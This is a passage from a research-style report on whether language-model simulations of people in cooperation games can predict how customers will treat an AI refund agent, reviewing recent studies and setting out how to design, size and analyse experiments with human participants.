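Both simulations match the human average exactly. But a developer using them to decide how generous to make the refund agent would conclude from the first that generosity makes no difference, and from the second that it backfires.

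Gao and Raffo's *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open-weight models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen always cooperated in both conditions, and Gemma and Falcon cooperated more than 87% of the time. Microsoft's Phi responded in the opposite direction from people, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% when partners changed. Even so, its average across the two conditions was 39%, much closer to people's 42% than the averages of the other three models.

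We can't infer much about today's best models from these results. The five models tested were already old, and each apparently played only one series of 100 rounds per condition. In the condition with changing partners, the model's opponent also had no memory, unlike the human participants.

Han and colleagues found a similar reversal in GPT-4. In the experiment they copied, people cooperated more when their neighbours stayed the same than when their neighbours changed, whereas GPT-4 did the opposite. GPT-3.5's cooperation stayed near 50% whatever the number of neighbours or the benefit of cooperating. Both models are out of date, but the comparison shows why a simulation should reproduce the effect of changing the rules as well as the level of cooperation.

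Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether a model that knows the rule people follow also follows it. He simulated a ten-round public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, using the same 20-token endowment and return of 0.4 as Fehr and Gächter. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while simulated contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. If both groups started at the same level, their contributions would be nine or ten tokens apart by the last round.

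Yet the largest model answered much like a person when Teo told it what the others would contribute on average and asked for its own contribution. For each extra token from the others, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. A developer who only asked the model about its strategy would have thought it a good simulation. Increasing the randomness of its output made its choices noisier but didn't produce different types of player. Mixing differently configured models closed about three-quarters of the gap in spread.

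Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, suggest that simulated participants fail to behave like people because they have nothing at stake. A language model learns to predict text about people who cooperate or cheat, but gains and loses nothing from what they do. Their pilot is weak evidence for this explanation. None of its 540 simulated agents was a free rider, compared with roughly 30% of people in similar tests, but Downes and colleagues acknowledge that one agent's choices could not affect another's payoff, so there was nothing to free-ride on. Manning and Horton's agents also had nothing at stake, yet they predicted people's first moves in new games. A lack of stakes therefore doesn't rule out accurate simulation, though it may matter more when players have to respond to each other.

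### Simulated people facing an AI

These comparisons all measure how well a simulation matches the way people play with other people. Even a close match can fail to predict how people play with an AI.

A simulation that correctly predicted how people play with each other would still mispredict how they play with AI if it treated all partners alike. In Karpus and colleagues' American trust game, it would overestimate sharing with the AI by 41 points. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with chat before every round, it would underestimate people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 by about 8 points. Lowering predicted cooperation by a fixed amount for AI partners would not fix both errors, because they are in opposite directions. The simulation would also fail to predict the change in people's strategies with GPT-5.2.

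A model might have learned these reactions from its training text, which includes plenty about distrust of machines. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested a related reaction called algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human expert even when the algorithm does better. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted an algorithm and a human expert on 27 tasks. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. People also tend to prefer the expert.

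The experimenters then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and had them bet on either the expert or the algorithm. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models now favoured the algorithm, often even when it had been less accurate. People in the original betting experiment had tended to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

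Bo and colleagues got different results when they repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. The average gap in trust was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than before and were better at betting on the stronger predictor. Bo and colleagues suggest that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people. Trusting a forecast is different from cooperating in a dilemma, but a simulated customer might also express a human wariness of machines without acting on it, and a model update might change its attitude.

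In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the refund case. They had 451 people and 31 simulated customers bring the same 165 airline and retail tasks to the same customer-service agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

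The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones, volunteering more details at once and complaining less when a conversation went badly. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also reports that simulated users are more polite than people and ask more questions. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

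The people in this experiment were playing assigned roles and had no real refund to gain by lying, so the results concern how customers communicate, not how honest they are. But if simulated customers are too agreeable even in ordinary conversations, the developer has little reason to trust them to predict how often real customers would try to cheat the agent.

### Predicting results before they exist

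To show that a simulation captures how people treat an AI, the developer would have to use it to predict the results of mixed experiments before they are run. The developer would fix the model, the prompts and the method of extracting choices, record the predictions, and only then recruit people. That way, the developer can't adjust the prompts until the simulation matches known results, and the model can't have seen the results in its training data. Anwar and Georgalos's results are already public, so a future model that reproduces them may just be repeating its training data.

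The forecasts should cover play between people as well as play with the agent, so that they also predict the machine penalty. Suppose customers are honest in 75% of disputes with a clerk and 65% of disputes with the agent, a penalty of 10 points. A simulation that predicts 60% and 50% is 15 points too low on both rates but gets the penalty right. A simulation that predicts 70% for both is off by only 5 points on each rate but predicts no penalty.

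The test needs more than one kind of agent. With a tit-for-tat agent, the person and both simulations in the earlier example would all cooperate half the time in the long run, so the developer would need agents that behave differently, such as one that always cooperates, to find out which simulation has the wrong reactions. The forecasts should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that people will treat the agent as they treat a clerk. If the developer wants to rely on the simulation for many kinds of dispute, they could follow Manning and Horton's method by first defining the full range of disputes and then testing a random sample of them on people.

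Most researchers who rely on simulated participants use a weaker approach that Hullman and colleagues call validate-then-simulate. These researchers show that a simulation matches people in one setting, then use it in a related setting without human data. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't rule out systematic errors in the new setting, though simulations remain useful for exploring ideas and choosing which experiments to run. The developer could, for instance, use simulated customers to find confusing instructions or to narrow twenty versions of the agent down to three, then test those three with people.

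Hullman and colleagues also describe statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = simulated average + (human average − simulated average on the same cases).

Suppose 10,000 simulated customers are honest in 80% of disputes. The developer also recruits 200 real customers, who are honest in 61% of their disputes, while the simulation predicts 79% for the same 200 cases. The corrected estimate is 80 + (61 − 79), or 62%. This estimate is more precise than one from the human sample alone only if the simulation is good at predicting which customers will be honest; otherwise, the simulated disputes add almost nothing.

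Calibration also requires human data from the setting being studied, so the 200 customers must have dealt with the agent and known that it was an AI. If they had dealt with a clerk instead, the corrected 62% would be an estimate of how honest customers are with clerks.

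## How to design experiments with human participants

To find out how customers will treat the refund agent, the developer eventually has to let people play the game with it. A good experiment would show whether the AI-only rate was a correct forecast and, if it wasn't, whether people reacted to the AI label or to the way the agent played. Few of the experiments described so far can do both.

### The same game in all three pairings

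A direct test uses the same game, with the same payoffs and ending rule, for all three pairings: AI with AI, people with AI, and people with people. The instructions differ only where they describe the partner. The model must also stay the same, and specifying only a product name doesn't guarantee that. Anwar and Georgalos used a dated snapshot of GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort fixed at medium, so an update couldn't change the agent during their four months of sessions.

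The developer should register the forecast from the AI-only experiment before recruiting people. The forecast should be precise enough that the results could contradict it. For example, it could state that "a person and the agent will both cooperate in 90% to 100% of rounds, because two copies of the agent did so in 98%".

Experimenters can settle much of a design in advance, as Bigoni (2025) did in registering *Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game*. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum or pass and let it grow. The registration, dated three days before the planned start, specifies the main outcome (a pair's earnings as a share of the maximum), the number of people in each of six treatments and the method of averaging across pairs. The treatments pair people with each other or with an algorithm, but never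 pair two algorithms. A test of whether AI-to-AI results carry over to experiments with people would need that pairing as well.

The pairings allow several comparisons, and each changes something different.

| Comparison | What differs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the agent, or a person and the agent | A person replaces one copy | Whether the AI-only forecast was right |
| A person and an agent labelled as AI, or two people labelled as people | The label and the partner's play | The total effect of replacing a clerk with the agent |
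| The same agent, labelled as AI or as a person | The label | The effect of identity |
| The agent or a person, under the same label | The partner's play | The effect of behaviour |

Experiments with two arms usually make only one of these comparisons. Kasberger and colleagues, for example, argue that claims about how much algorithms cooperate have limited value without a human benchmark. They compare pairs of people with pairs of algorithms, which changes both players at once, so the comparison can't show how a person and an algorithm would play together.

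The most common two-arm design compares a human partner with an AI partner, each truthfully labelled. In Anwar and Georgalos's version, which had chat before every round, the two kinds of partner also behaved differently, so the design doesn't quite isolate the partner's identity as they say it does. GPT-5.2 stated a rule for the repeated game in 80.4% of its conversation turns, while people talking to each other did so in 3.0% of theirs, and their typical message was two words long. The 8-point difference in participants' cooperation therefore combines the effects of the label, the partner's moves and the partner's messages. The difference was already there in the first round, but participants had chatted by then. A shop that wants to replace clerks with this agent might care only about the combined effect, but one that wants to improve the agent needs to separate the three.

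In a one-shot game without chat, or in the first round of the first supergame, truthful labels are enough to isolate the effect of the partner's identity, because participants choose before they have seen the partner do anything. That effect still includes what people expect a machine to do, so the experimenter should ask some participants to predict the partner's choice and pay them if they are accurate. Asking everyone is risky because the question may change how people play.

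The effects of a partner's behaviour and identity are harder to separate in later rounds. An experimenter can isolate the effect of behaviour without deception by telling all participants that their partner may be a person or an AI, then assigning one or the other at random. Isolating the effect of identity over many rounds, however, usually involves lying to someone.

### One model under three labels

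In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants aged 18 to 29 each played three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. They believed they were playing a person in one game, a language model in another and a rule-based program in the third, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the opponent's moves in all three. Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed person, 47.7% with the supposed language model and 47.5% with the supposed program.

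Using the same model under every label removes a confound that remains when labels are truthful. The estimated machine penalty with this design is about 6 points, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the supposed person and the language model, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from roughly 1 to 12 points. The p-values for the two comparisons with the supposed person are 0.029 and 0.026, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The 50-round averages also include the model's replies to any early defections, and those replies could have widened a small initial gap.

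The paper is also unclear about the order of play. One passage describes a random order, but another describes the experimenter posing as the human opponent "on the third trial". If participants always played the supposed person last, they had already played 100 rounds by then, and practice could explain some of the difference.

The experiment also found that men and women reacted differently. Men cooperated most with the supposed person (58.4%) and least with the supposed program (42.4%), while women cooperated more with the supposed program (52.7%) than with the language model. There were only 15 people of each gender, so it would take a much larger experiment to show that the difference is real. One of the figures also looks like a copying error. The paper gives the same rate and standard deviation for women with the language model as for men with the program, but the overall averages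 imply that the women's rate was about 44%, not 42.4%.

Participants who suspect deception may stop taking the labels seriously, and those who learn of it afterwards may distrust the next experimenter. A developer can better measure the initial penalty by using truthful labels in a one-shot game, and can then use longer games to measure the total effect.

### How many people it takes

Suppose people cooperate 60% of the time with a clerk and 49% of the time with the agent in a one-shot game. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

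n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.49 and p₂ = 0.60, the term in square brackets is 0.4899 and the squared difference is 0.0121, so each arm needs about 318 people. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample, so detecting 49% against 54.5% takes about 1,290 people per arm.

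By the same formula, detecting the difference between 54.0% and 47.7% would take about 985 people per arm. Jiang, Yang and colleagues could detect it with 30 people in total because each person played under every label for 50 rounds, which removes much of the variation between people. But participants saw all three labels and could guess what the experiment was about. The participants were also young, and nearly all used language models at least weekly, so their results are weak evidence about the customers of an online shop.

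Adding rounds is not a substitute for adding people, because one person's choices resemble each other. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 54 people in an arm made 1,620 choices, yet the 8.4-point difference in participants' cooperation had a p-value of 0.051, which implies a standard error of about 4.3 points. An experiment with that standard error has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference is about 12 points or more.

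A modest machine penalty is still possible after a null result. In the last three supergames, for example, participants cooperated 3 points more with GPT-5.2 than with a person, but the 95% interval ran from about 7 points less to 13 points more. Developers who want to claim there is no penalty should decide beforehand how large a penalty they would accept, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

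People who play each other aren't independent observations. A participant who meets a defector in one supergame may defect against the next partner, who may then do the same to someone else. Bigoni's plan therefore divides participants into groups whose members meet only each other, and counts each group as one observation per day. Groups have 20 people when people play each other and ten when they play the algorithm, which fills the other role. With 17 groups in each of the six treatments, the 1,360 participants form 102 independent groups. That may still be too few to detect small effects, since the plan's power calculation assumes a large one.

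Anwar and Georgalos were less strict. They write that their tests of joint cooperation use pairs as units in the treatment with human partners, but the published statistics match 54 individuals. Two members of a pair have the same joint rate by definition, so counting both exaggerates the precision. The 14-point gap in joint cooperation is large enough that it would probably still be significant if each pair were counted once, though with a higher p-value.

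### Choices that change the result

A scripted agent follows the same rule with everyone, and the experimenter can make it defect at a chosen moment. The shop would deploy a live model, but a live model behaves slightly differently with each participant. The developer could use the live model for the main comparison and a script to find out why people responded as they did. The instructions should describe either partner accurately, because participants told that a script is "an advanced AI" may expect more of it.

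The instructions also need to say who receives the machine's earnings, because von Schenk and colleagues found that people treat a machine better when they know that another person receives its money. For the refund agent, the developer should write "the shop bears the loss", since that is true.

Chat can affect cooperation more than the label does. A single conversation before play greatly raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2, so an experiment that lets people talk to the agent but not to the clerk would mostly measure the effect of talking. It is also easy to attribute the AI's words to people when analysing the messages. When Anwar and Georgalos pooled both speakers' statements, 41.8% of those in conversations held with GPT-5.2 before every round contained an explicit rule, compared with 3.0% in conversations between people. Counting only what people wrote, the figure with GPT-5.2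 was 3.1%.

To measure how participants react to an agent, an experiment needs to show them what that agent did. The group totals that Mutzner and colleagues showed would not be enough. An experiment on a refund dispute would need to give participants feedback on the agent's individual actions.

When repeated games end at random, one arm of an experiment could get longer games by chance. Anwar and Georgalos drew the lengths in advance and used the same ones in every session, without telling participants what they were. Participants also had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing.

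The choice of participants can greatly change the result, as the gap between Japan and the United States in the trust game showed, so the shop should recruit from the countries where it sells. If it uses several sites, it should assign people to every arm at each site. Otherwise, a difference between cities may be mistaken for an effect of the partner.

### Estimating strategies

A participant who cooperates in 80% of rounds might retaliate once and forgive, or might exploit a generous agent every fifth round. Strategy frequency estimation tries to tell such people apart. The experimenter lists candidate strategies, compares what each would have done with what a person actually did, and allows for a small chance of error, γ, in every round. If strategy k correctly predicts m of a person's T choices, the likelihood of those choices under that strategy is

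P(k) = (1 − γ)ᵐ × γᵀ⁻ᵐ.

Here is a five-round example with γ = 0.1, in which the partner defects once.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Matches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | C | D | C | C | C | | |
| Participant's moves | C | C | D | C | C | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | 5 | 0.590 |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | 3 | 0.007 |

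These choices are nine times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always cooperate, and 81 times as likely as under grim trigger. The method doesn't assign each person to one strategy. It finds the error rate and the shares of strategies in the population, πₖ, that make everyone's choices most likely, by maximising

Σᵢ ln(Σₖ πₖPᵢ(k)),

where i stands for each participant and the shares add up to 1.

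Estimates of which strategies people use can predict how customers would treat a stricter agent, which a cooperation rate can't. If most customers play tit-for-tat, an agent that quickly returns to cooperating after a dispute will win back their cooperation, but if most play grim trigger, the first false accusation may permanently end it.

But the method can tell the strategies apart only when someone defects. If the participant and the partner in the example had both cooperated throughout, all three strategies would have had a likelihood of 0.590. Defections were rare in Anwar and Georgalos's games with chat, so their estimates for those games are less reliable. The same agent can also appear to change strategy. The estimated share of grim trigger in GPT-5.2's play was 7.5% without chat, 42.9% with one chat and zero with chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos attribute these differences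 to the histories the model faced, not to a change in its strategy.

The number of candidate strategies also matters. One study used six, while the earlier experiment it followed used 24. A longer list can fit unusual players better, but short games may not contain enough information to choose among so many strategies.

An experimenter can get more information by having a scripted agent defect once, in a randomly chosen round, and observing whether people forgive it. Experimenters can also ask people for their plans. Bigoni's participants submit a strategy each day and can revise it the next, which shows what they intend to do in situations that never come up.

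### Giving people time to learn

People may treat an AI differently once they know it well, and evidence from a related field suggests that short experiments miss some of this change. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. An earlier review of the same studies had found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

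The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials with no practice and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and only three of those ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

In studies where the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the team's performance was 0.31 standard deviations below that of the better partner alone. When participants got both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 above. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. Three studies with trial-by-trial data provide some more direct evidence. In those studies, people learned to follow the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

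These results concern how well a team performs, not whether its members cooperate when they could gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, players usually get perfect feedback because they see their partner's move after every round. Customers often lack such feedback. If the agent says that the shop has no record of a fault, the customer may never learn whether that was true. Stefan Herzog, who worked on the reanalysis, similarly says in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot's answers don't count as independent feedback because they can be wrong. Learning whether to trust an agent may therefore be easier in a laboratory game than in a real dispute.

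The developer could test this by randomly choosing some participants to be told afterwards whether the agent's statements were true. The experiment should run over several days (Bigoni's runs over five) and report early and late cooperation separately. A single average would hide a penalty that disappears by the third dispute or takes three disputes to develop.

### Running live games

Experiments with several people at once are hard to run online, because one person who stops participating can spoil the whole group's data. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, that handles much of this difficulty. It shows the experimenter who has gone inactive and lets them send an attention check or replace a participant. Experimenters can build a study without writing code by combining ready-made stages, such as a comprehension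 check, a chat, a survey and a payout. Language models can join as participants or mediators, and the platform connects to the recruitment service Prolific.

In 12 months of public access to the platform, 88 experimenter accounts created 597 experiments, which recorded 9,195 participant entries. Many of the experiments were drafts, and 74% of the 222 from the last six months had no participants. But one team ran an election experiment on the platform with 1,000 people in groups of four, without any programming. Another studied bargaining among 300 people in groups of three, each with a private AI assistant. That team had to build its own stage for the bargaining, and a repeated refund dispute might need one too.

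Live agents caused problems that scripted ones wouldn't. Early versions replied to nearly every message, and faster models later dominated conversations, so the developers added an adjustable typing speed. Some agents made puns when participants had names like "Anonymous Bear". A developer comparing an agent with a clerk would have to decide whether to slow the agent down. Slowing it removes one difference between it and the clerk, but customers will be dealing with the fast version.

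Some of the platform's convenient features can undermine a controlled experiment. Experimenters can edit an agent's prompt while people are playing, which is useful in a pilot but would ruin a registered test. Replacing people who leave keeps the groups full, but if more people leave games with the AI than games with a person, the people remaining in the two arms are no longer comparable. The developer should report how many people left each arm.

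### Using both kinds of experiment

Experiments with people also have problems predicting what customers will do, partly because the stakes are usually small. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, defecting against a cooperator earned an extra 7 points, which were worth 56p if the computer drew that supergame for payment and nothing otherwise. Someone who wouldn't cheat for 56p might still exaggerate the damage to a £900 laptop. The game's participants were students, and sessions averaged less than 40 minutes.

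Models change faster than researchers publish. The GPT-5.2 snapshot dates from December 2025, and the current version of the paper is from October 2026. A company can test its own models faster than that, but it can't recruit hundreds of people every time it changes a prompt.

AI-only experiments are most useful for choosing which agents to test with people. If the developer has 60 versions of the refund agent, testing each on 318 people would take more than 19,000 participants. Games between agents, and against scripts that lie once or always defect, can eliminate versions with faults that don't depend on how people react, such as breaking promises or never forgiving a mistake. The developer should then keep versions that behave differently from one another, not just those that cooperate most in self-play, because the most cooperative persona in Wang, Song and colleagues' experiment got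 less cooperation from people than the fair one did.

Researchers could then test three of the agents with people, using a human clerk as the baseline. Comparing each agent with the clerk means three comparisons, which makes a false positive more likely. A simple correction for this raises the number of participants needed to detect a difference between 49% and 60% from 318 to about 424 per arm, or roughly 1,700 across the four arms. At Anwar and Georgalos's average payment, that would cost about £25,000, though a one-shot dispute should cost less because it takes less time.

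One of the three places is worth giving to a version that did badly in the AI-only games for a reason that might not matter to people, such as a low cooperation rate with a copy of itself. If customers cooperate with this version as much as with the others, the developer will know that the screening has been discarding good agents.
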